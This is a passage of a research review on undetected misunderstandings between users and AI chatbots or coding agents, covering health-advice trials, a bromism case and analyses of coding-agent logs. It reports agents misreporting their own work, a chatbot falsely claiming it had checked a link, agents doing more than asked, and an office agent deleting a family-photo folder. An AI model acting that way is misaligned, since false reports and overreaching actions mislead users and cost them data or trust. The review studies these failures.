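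A person who realised the mistake would probably have said, "Oh, the bottle!", and both sides would have known about the misunderstanding. ChatGPT switched readings without saying so, and a hurried user could easily read its two sympathetic replies without noticing the mistake. Pütz and Esposito conclude that chatbots leave it to users to identify trouble. They based this on a few exchanges they constructed themselves with a model that is now old, so the example shows how a misreading can go unnoticed but not how often this happens.

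Erdal looked at what users do when they recognise an error. He found 24 conversations in WildChat in which a user pursued a factual mistake over several turns, and he identified four kinds of response:

- Users contradicted the chatbot from their own knowledge.
- They tested it with questions to which they already knew the answer.
- They asked whether it had made something up or deceived them.
- They complained to it directly.

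Erdal's thesis takes its title from the complaint of a user who wanted the support page for a laptop and kept getting wrong links from ChatGPT. ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked". It had never checked the link, so a user who believed this would have gained a new false belief. Models differ widely in how they respond to objections. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, found that some almost completely resisted users' corrections, while others gave way easily.

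Users in Erdal's conversations could recognise the errors because they had something to compare the answers with, such as a link that didn't work or a fact they already knew. Ruth had nothing to check the paste against. Erdal found his conversations by searching for users' reports of trouble and for repeated apologies, so his collection can't include a misunderstanding like hers.

### How the two failures combine

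A misunderstood request stays hidden if the listener doesn't ask about it and the speaker doesn't spot it in the reply. In a simplified form:

share undetected = (1 − a) × (1 − v × n)

Here a is the chance that the listener asks before acting, v the chance that the reply visibly conflicts with what the speaker meant, and n the chance that the speaker notices a visible conflict. The values below are invented, and the speaker is equally attentive in every row.

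| Listener | a | v | n | Undetected, out of 100 misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 45 |
| A model that asks less | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 58 |
| A model that asks less and whose replies show fewer conflicts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 74 |

A model that rarely checks and always replies fluently could therefore leave many more misunderstandings undetected, even if its users were as careful as before. The real number could be even higher, because the formula treats the two chances of detection as independent. When the model misses an ambiguity in a request, the user may be unable to see it too.

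The evidence for each part of this explanation varies:

| Part of the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models seldom ask (a is low) | Measured in older models, but human assistants in one comparison also seldom asked |
| People miss visible conflicts (n is well below 1) | Tested in text chats between people, not with current models |
| People repair less when they know the partner is a machine | Tested with Cleverbot |
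| People repair less when they can't see mistakes | Tested with GPT-4.1 and 40 people |
| Fluent replies show fewer conflicts (v is low) | Inferred from examples |
| Users take a smooth reply as a sign that the model understood them | Inferred from how people treat one another's replies |

The explanation of why a user like Ruth doesn't check depends largely on the last two parts, which are the only parts that haven't been tested directly. Fluency itself also may not be to blame, because a fluent reply can expose a misreading if it states which reading the model chose. If the chatbot had written, "Here's a version for guests who'd rather avoid nuts," Ruth would probably have corrected it at once. She couldn't see the mistake from the recipe because it suited both a preference and an allergy.

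An experiment could test whether people miss a misreading because the reply is polished or because it fits both the intended and the mistaken reading. Researchers could give people a private goal, have a model misread their request in the same way each time, and vary how polished the reply is and whether it states the mistaken reading. If polish stops people from checking, they should catch fewer mistakes in the polished replies even when the reading is stated. If the ambiguity is the problem, stating the reading should help however polished the reply is.

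## What went wrong when people asked chatbots about their health?

A transcript like Ruth's doesn't show what the user needed, but in a health experiment, researchers can write the patient's story and have doctors decide what the patient should do, then compare each conversation with both. Many people ask chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had done so in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

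Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. It worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance.
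2. Four other doctors read the scenarios and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers combined these into a list of relevant conditions for each scenario.
3. Each participant received one or two scenarios, written as if the events were happening to them. The text included details about their life and medical history that they didn't need.
4. The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.
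5. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers counted the second answer as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
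| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the participants with models, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40 percent. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Most people in every group chose the wrong one, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

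### On the way to the model

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent. The average was about 69 percent, compared with 95 percent when the models had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models weren't getting necessary information.

The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

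With only 30 conversations, the true share in which the user's first message was incomplete could be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. But the researchers picked the 30 conversations at random, whether or not they ended in a mistake, and some of the users whose first messages were incomplete later filled in the gaps.

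Calling an omitted symptom "user error" is also harsh, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. That is one reason doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects to judging medical chatbots on "preformulated" cases, because such tests skip the stage at which a patient's complaint becomes a usable description.

Missing information may not explain the whole drop from 95 to 69 percent. The researchers asked for the names of conditions when they questioned the models directly, but a user might ask only what to do, and a model could sensibly tell them to go to hospital without naming a condition. Several users also asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to cover.

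In one example, two people described the same scenario to GPT-4o, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The first reported "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The second wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever," described the same stiff neck and trouble with light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

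Bean and colleagues call the messages very similar, but only the second person mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o therefore had some reason to treat the messages differently. The first message was still worrying, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, as GPT-4o told the second person. It could also have asked the first person how the headache began.

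GPT-4o may have taken the missing word "suddenly" to mean that the pain had come on gradually, which would be the same kind of inference Ruth made from the missing warning. But Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes had such a large effect. Models can also give different answers to the same message, so one reply to each person doesn't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

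### On the way back

Users often left a relevant condition out of their final answers even when the model had mentioned it. A relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations but in fewer than 34.5 percent of final answers, so users left it out in roughly half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned one.

The models made this harder by also suggesting wrong conditions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The University of Oxford (2026) adds in its announcement of the trial that replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, which made it hard to find the best course of action. Newer models can have a similar problem. *CARE-Bench* gives an example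 from May 2026 in which a reply from ChatGPT-5.5 contained relevant medical information but was inconsistent about what to do.

A participant who left out the right condition might have misread the reply and misunderstood which condition the model considered most likely. They might instead have understood the reply but disagreed with it, forgotten the condition, or listed only the one they thought most likely, even though the question asked for every condition they considered relevant.

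A few participants explained their decisions. Two seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and used it later to test the model's suggestions, which would make the conversation look incomplete to anyone counting the symptoms they had mentioned.

### How much of this was misreading?

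The failures in the trial had different causes, and only some of them fit the definition of a pragmatic misreading:

| What happened | What kind of failure it was |
|---|---|
| A user left out an important symptom | Missing information, since the model could have understood everything the user did say |
| A model wrote mainly about "Saudi Arabia" or "pre-eclampsia", terms the user had mentioned but that weren't central to the scenario | Probably pragmatic, because the model mistook a side detail for the point of the message |
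| A model gave a UK participant part of a US phone number and Australia's emergency number | A mistake about the user's situation |
| A model began with a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details | An error of judgement |
| GPT-4o recommended rest for a severe headache with a stiff neck | An error of judgement, possibly with a pragmatic cause |
| A user trusted a model because it seemed confident | Pragmatic if the user misjudged what the wording conveyed, otherwise over-reliance |

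Gaps in the models' knowledge and judgement mattered most for choosing a course of action. Given the entire scenario, the models still chose wrongly 44 percent of the time, so many participants would have received bad advice even if communication had been perfect. For naming conditions, the models had nearly all the knowledge they needed, so most of the drop in accuracy must have come from the conversation or from how participants wrote their answers.

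The trial is strong evidence that useful information gets lost between people and models, but it provides only a handful of possible examples of misreading. Bean and colleagues didn't sort the conversations by whether the person or the model had misunderstood the other. Asking participants what the model had recommended would have helped distinguish those who misread the advice from those who disagreed with it.

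Some misunderstandings were resolved. In one conversation, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the user steered it to a correct conclusion.

The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. The trial had no group that talked to a doctor or nurse, so it can't show how much more people would have told a human professional.

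### Patients played by a model

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have revealed the problem. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times about each scenario, making 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, much more often than people did, and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, somewhat more often than people did. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

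A test with simulated patients could still be useful if it showed which scenarios would give people trouble. The researchers therefore used linear regression to estimate how much scores with people rose as scores with simulated patients rose. For the course of action, scenarios that scored ten points higher with simulated patients scored only two to three points higher with people, on average. For naming conditions, the estimated slopes were all close to zero or slightly negative, and the researchers found no relationship. The simulation would therefore have shown almost nothing about which scenarios people would find hardest when naming a relevant condition.

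The models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right.

The simulated patients had instructions to describe the case in everyday language, but none to forget symptoms, hold some back or wander off the subject. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that varies more of this behaviour by controlling the patient's symptoms, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. The researchers based it on an analysis of 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot,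 which found wide differences in how people communicate and express emotion. Fifteen people who tried to tell the simulator's conversations from real ones were right 55 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

They then used five types of simulated patient to test how well four models judged urgency. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result, which supports the concern about tests in which every patient is clear and cooperative. But a simulated conversation can look real to a reader and still not predict how a real patient would fare, so simulators like this one need the same comparison with people that Bean and colleagues made.

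Simulated users are also unreliable outside medicine. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people on a shop's customer-service tasks. The simulated users made models look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76 and people scored 92.7.

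### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. More questions could reduce how much information users leave out, but they wouldn't necessarily help users choose among the model's suggestions.

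A larger trial at Google offers some evidence on the value of having chatbots ask users questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited users of the Fitbit health app to discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot, and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Later, 1,228 participants reported the diagnosis a health professional had given them, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five.

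The chatbot versions that interviewed users were 27.6 percent more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions doctors learn or chose its own. So users who lead the conversation seem to leave out some information they would readily give if asked.

The trial studied real patients with real symptoms, but it measured the chatbot's list of diagnoses rather than what patients understood from it or did next. It therefore tested only communication from patient to chatbot. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which predates 2026, and the researchers had to rely on participants to report their diagnoses correctly.

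OpenAI launched a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how urgently it tells people to seek care. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. The researchers used written cases rather than patients, so these errors can't have come from patients leaving out information.

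The same evaluation included cases in which friends or family played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that this significantly changed the recommendations in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A patient who writes "My husband says it's nothing" may be asking whether he is wrong. If a model treats his opinion as evidence about the symptoms, it may have misunderstood why she mentioned it, or it may simply have given his opinion too much weight.

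Google has also tried a chatbot in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford trial's comparison with a current model, testing people who consult it about a known problem against people who use their usual sources.

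### A chemistry answer and a diet

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. His doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, which is poisoning caused by too much bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025) describes a man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He found only advice about cutting down on sodium, and decided to eliminate chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

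His plan rested on a mistaken assumption, because the body needs chloride, and *Cancer-Myth* and *MedRedFlag* show how often models leave such assumptions in patients' questions uncorrected. But nobody knows what he typed. The conversation could have gone wrong in at least three ways:

1. He asked what can replace chloride without mentioning food. ChatGPT answered a question about chemistry, and he read the answer as advice about his diet. He would then have misread the answer, because he knew what he wanted the substitute for and ChatGPT didn't.
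2. He said that he wanted to change his diet, and ChatGPT suggested bromide anyway. Either it misread the purpose of his question or it gave dangerously wrong advice about food.
3. ChatGPT told him that the swap was for something other than eating, and he overlooked this or ignored it.

The doctors' test makes the first version plausible. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A chemist could have given much the same answer to a question about chemical compounds. The doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked why they wanted to know.

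However, the doctors never saw the man's chat log, and they could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They learned about the conversation from him as he recovered from psychosis, months after he had started the diet. They write that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The quoted phrase could mean that ChatGPT's answer pointed to those other purposes, which would favour the third version. It could also be the doctors' own guess about what the answer referred to, and Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* interprets it that way. The case is only a possible example of a pragmatic misreading, because the chat log is the most important evidence and it is missing.

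In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth reported putting the man's question to four chatbots, although he can't have had the original wording either. None of them made the same mistake. He thought their answers were good but left things out in ways a reader wouldn't notice.

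## How often do coding agents misread their users, and what do the logs miss?

The chat log that might explain the bromism case is missing, but many programmers publish their chat logs. They work with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, and some use tools that save each conversation alongside the code. Researchers can read what the programmer asked for, what the agent did and what the programmer wrote next.

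Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 repositories. (A repository holds a project's code and the history of changes to it.) In about three-fifths of the sessions the agent ran inside a code editor. In the rest it ran from the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs. The researchers found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. They identified them as follows:

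1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only beside an instruction in the third. It wrote a record of each breakdown, with quotations, and the researchers dropped the records it had little confidence in.
2. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each record. Only 54 percent of the 29,896 records passed.
3. Two people checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93 percent of them genuine. Two people also read 30 sessions to see what the model had missed, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.
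4. GPT-5.4 labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, why, how much damage it did and how it ended.

An episode could have more than one label, so these shares add up to more than 100 percent:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
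| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% |

Misread intent accounts for about 4,300 episodes, or about a quarter of the objections. This doesn't mean that agents misread a quarter of all developers' requests.

### Plausible but wrong

In 44.10 percent of the misread-intent episodes, the developer's request left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a reasonable guess. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and made the page load more items as the reader scrolled. The developer, who had apparently expected numbered pages or a "next" button, then asked how to get to the next page. Until then they had seemed to agree, because both used the word "pagination".

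Agents also repeatedly took a question as permission to change something. When a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape", the agent changed the shape of the slides, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape. Unlike Ruth's chatbot, which took a firm request for a mild wish, this agent read a request for action into a question. Its interpretation was understandable, since a manager who asks why a slide is landscape may well want someone to fix it. Tang and colleagues classed the episode both as a misreading and as doing more than the developer asked. They found that 39 percent of the episodes in which an agent did too much also involved a misreading.

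The 44.10 percent figure is less certain than the 26.95 percent figure. GPT-5.4's labels for what went wrong matched the experts' in 84 percent of a sample, but its labels for the cause matched in only 72 percent. The experts had initially agreed with one another on the cause 65 percent of the time. An incomplete request is also easier to recognize after it has gone wrong. For example, "Could we paginate?" seems complete to someone who has never thought of endless scrolling as a kind of pagination.

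### What "done" leaves out

Users can also misunderstand what an agent has done when the agent misreports its work. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check again that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

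A developer who reads "done" will usually assume the agent has checked its work, as Grice's maxim of Quality would suggest, but the agent may have edited the files without running them. The 22.58 percent figure counts inaccurate reports, many of which developers understood correctly, so it doesn't measure how often developers misread agents.

A false report can also hide a misread request, since a developer who believes the work is finished has less reason to inspect it. The roughly 3,600 episodes of misreporting in the logs are those developers discovered, often because something visibly failed.

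How common such reports seem depends on the definition. Those 3,600 episodes amount to about 18 per 100 sessions, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8 percent of sessions. SWE-chat is a growing collection of command-line sessions, and an early version supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

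### Corrections and trends

Only 9.33 percent of episodes have a visible resolution in the logs, partly because developers seldom write back to confirm that something now works. Of these, 91.49 percent were resolved after the developer objected, and 5.52 percent when the developer took over the work. The agent corrected its own mistake in the remaining 2.99 percent, or about 45 episodes.

The researchers counted only episodes in which the developer objected, so they would usually miss cases where an agent noticed its misreading and fixed it before the developer saw anything. The finding therefore doesn't show that agents almost never catch their own mistakes. The selection also affects the damage figures. In about 90 percent of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. But developers who object can often stop a mistake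 before it spreads, so mistakes that nobody notices may do more damage.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Agents probably improved, but the rate may also have fallen because command-line sessions became more common. Those sessions had about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13 in code editors. Developers may also have read the agents' work less closely and missed more misunderstandings.

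Broken instructions made up a growing share of episodes both in code editors and on the command line. Misread intent fell as a share overall, but Tang and colleagues found no clear trend within either setting. The overall fall may therefore reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreadings were a smaller share of episodes. False reports grew as a share overall, but the increase was not statistically significant within either setting.

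### Do developers object to half of what agents do?

The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, contained 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts. Tang and colleagues quote its finding that developers pushed back in 41 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in 5 percent. By September, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, or 50.2 percent including interruptions. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3 percent of turns.

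These rates are around ten times the 5 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies share some sessions. One misreading can provoke several objections, which Tang and colleagues would usually record as a single episode. Baumann and colleagues also count reports of ordinary bugs, and their "correction" category includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The 50 percent therefore measures how often developers redirect agents for any reason, and an unknown share of those redirections follow misreadings. A model labelled the prompts, and its labels matched people's about 79 percent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

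### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Developers in these logs often start with a vague request and add to it as they see the results. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects agents by giving them 75 programming tasks from existing tests in two ways. In one, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, a language model played a terse, demanding developer who began with a brief description, inspected the agent's work and gradually revealed the remaining requirements. Both versions used the same checks to test whether the final code was correct.

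| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Success roughly halved for the two strongest models, which newer versions have since replaced. Misreading explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed attempts, and "misinterpretation or bad assumption" made up about 14 percent of the labels. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. Another 12 percent were for cases where the simulated developer never mentioned a necessary requirement.

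Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, stayed closer to real conversations by rebuilding 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. Their simulated user speaks only when the agent being tested does something that would have prompted one of the original user's comments. They scored the final code and counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections. But they kept only sessions with a clear goal and a checkable result, which excluded many of the requests that are easiest to misunderstand.

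Simulated developers don't behave much like real ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated replies with what developers had written at the same point in a session, and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The simulator from SWE-INTERACT, using goals supplied by Kim and colleagues, scored 35.0, and their own simulator scored 53.2. When they replayed whole sessions with a new agent, the SWE-Together simulator accepted the work or told the agent to continue, without steering it, at least once in 96 percent of them.

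A simulated user also has the requirements in its instructions, and in SWE-INTERACT it could search the agent's files after every message. Someone like Ruth may not know which requirement she forgot to mention, and may read only the reply. These tests can show whether an agent recovers once somebody objects, but not how often a person would object.

### What silence means

Tang and colleagues were studying visible objections, so in the second pass they discarded about 5,300 records because the developer had not objected. That was sensible for their purpose, since GPT-5.4 often criticised an agent for something the developer may have been happy with. But the discarded records would also have included any misreading that GPT-5.4 spotted and the developer missed.

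Other researchers treat a lack of objection as approval. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page offers 31,930 of the collection's prompts as a test of coding agents, and marks an answer as "accepted" unless the developer's next message pushes back. An agent could therefore improve its score by misreading developers less often, or by misreading them in ways that are harder to notice.

The SWE-chat collection doesn't include sessions in which the developer gave up and threw away the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

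Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that users didn't object to. They had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, using notes that it and two other models had made on each turn. Claude found some kind of failure in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but the reply is plausible enough that neither side mentions it. If the user really hadn't noticed, this is an undetected misunderstanding.

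The 79 percent doesn't measure the share of failures that users miss. Most of the conversations were a single request and reply, so the user had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the share without a visible reaction was 50 percent. Users who said nothing may have noticed the problem and left. The models judged only from the conversation, so they could not have detected an unstated need like Ruth's.

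The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single requests. The failure rate fell from about 42 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to results being easy to check and users knowing enough to check them. Coding logs may therefore show a larger share of misunderstandings than logs of people asking about recipes or symptoms.

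### Looking beyond the objections

To find misunderstandings that drew no objection, researchers can plant errors, question both sides, look at what happened later, or interview users.

When researchers plant errors, they know how many there are and can measure what share people catch. But that share depends on which errors they choose. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 6 of 21 people identified a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only 1 identified a factual error. Planted errors also tend to be clear violations, because researchers have to be sure they are errors. The pagination example would be hard to plant, since endless scrolling is a mistake only for a user who wanted something else.

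A researcher could deal with that problem by questioning both the developer and the agent. Before the work starts, the researcher would privately ask the developer what the result must do. Afterwards, the researcher would ask the developer what the agent had built and the agent what it thought the developer wanted, then compare the answers. The experiment with Mandarin speakers worked in a similar way and found misunderstandings that neither partner suspected. However, a developer who has just listed their requirements may check the work more carefully than usual.

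Raghavendra and colleagues did something similar for the agent's side by having each agent save a plan before writing any code. Another model then compared the plan with the requirements that the simulated developer had not yet revealed. The best plans covered more than 80 percent of those requirements. Almost every model scored lower on its first version of the code, partly because the grader was more generous to plans. An agent's account of what it understood is therefore useful evidence, but the agent may not act on that understanding.

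Plans may also reveal misreadings. In SWE-chat, the step in which an agent finishes planning and starts the work made up 0.1 percent of its actions, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before a user interrupted. Many users may have seen from the plan that the agent had misunderstood them. They may also have interrupted then because it was a convenient time to change direction.

Later outcomes can reveal problems that no one mentioned in the conversation. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4 percent of the code agents wrote reached the version that developers saved to the project's history. Developers had deleted about 30 percent. In some cases they may have been rejecting a misreading without saying so, and in others they may have changed their minds. Survival doesn't prove that the code was a success either. More code survived when the agent had written nearly everything, but Baumann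 and colleagues point out that those developers may have inspected it less.

Expert reviewers can find faults that automatic tests miss. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running the now long-outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of a set of programming tasks. METR's reviewers read a sample of its work and found none of it ready to add to the project as it stood. But reviewers judge by a project's general standards and may not know what a particular developer wanted.

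Users sometimes discover a misunderstanding too late to prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. The user might never have looked for a missing folder of old receipts.

Interviews and first-person accounts can explain what a log leaves unclear, such as why somebody gave up. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) studied eighteen public accounts of building software with AI. One woman with no programming experience rebuilt her app three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. She knew something was wrong, but a log of her sessions might show only a series of fresh starts. However, people who write such accounts have all noticed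 some kind of trouble, and their memories may be unreliable.

Replaying a session might help users notice what they missed. Kim and colleagues showed 16 developers how three different agents might have handled work from the developers' own sessions, and 14 changed their ranking of the agents. The study was about choosing an agent, but researchers could use the same method to show developers a different interpretation of a request and ask which one they had meant.

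### Estimating the rest

If researchers knew what share of misreadings drew an objection, they could estimate the total from the logs:

total misreadings = misreadings with an objection ÷ share that draw an objection

In the main experiment of *Is That Clear?*, people who read answers with planted errors named the error in 30 to 38 percent of cases. If users objected to misreadings at the same rate, a set of logs in which 100 misreadings drew an objection would contain about 260 (100 ÷ 0.38) to 330 (100 ÷ 0.30) misreadings in total. Between 160 and 230 of them would have drawn no objection.

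Users would have noticed some of those misreadings without mentioning them. People in the experiment said afterwards that they had noticed 40 to 50 percent of the errors, which corresponds to about 130 misreadings at either end of the range. On these figures, users would have objected to 100, noticed about 30 others without saying so, and missed 130 to 200.

These rates may not transfer to coding, because the participants were judging prepared answers about everyday choices such as earbuds, hotels and apartments. A developer can run the code and often has several chances to spot a mistake. With three independent chances at 30 percent each, a developer would catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, of mistakes, and the total would be only about 150. But the participants had a list of requirements beside the answer and instructions to compare the two. A developer may have to find one wrong assumption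 among dozens of changed files, without a written requirement to check against.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Share that draw an objection | Total, if 100 drew one | Drew no objection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 667 | 567 |
| 30% | 333 | 233 |
| 38% | 263 | 163 |
| 60% | 167 | 67 |
| 80% | 125 | 25 |

A single rate also hides differences between misreadings. If there were 100 obvious misreadings and 100 subtle ones, and developers objected to 80 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones, the logs would contain only those 85. Anyone who studied the logs would conclude that subtle misreadings are rare, although they were just as common as obvious ones.

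Researchers could search the same sessions twice to estimate the total number of misreadings without borrowing a rate. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing trapped animals and then counting how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that developers objected to 100 misreadings. Reviewers who know what each developer wanted, but can't see the objections, then find 90 misreadings in the same sessions, including 30 of those 100. The reviewers found 30 percent of the misreadings that developers caught, so they probably found about 30 percent of all misreadings. The total would then be about 90 ÷ 0.3, or 300.

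That calculation assumes that the reviewers are equally likely to find a misreading whether or not the developer objected to it. In practice, developers and reviewers would both tend to find the obvious ones. If the reviewers found 30 percent of the misreadings that developers caught but only 15 percent of the others, their 60 additional finds would represent 400 misreadings that developers missed, and the true total would be 500.

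## Do clarifying questions and other remedies work?

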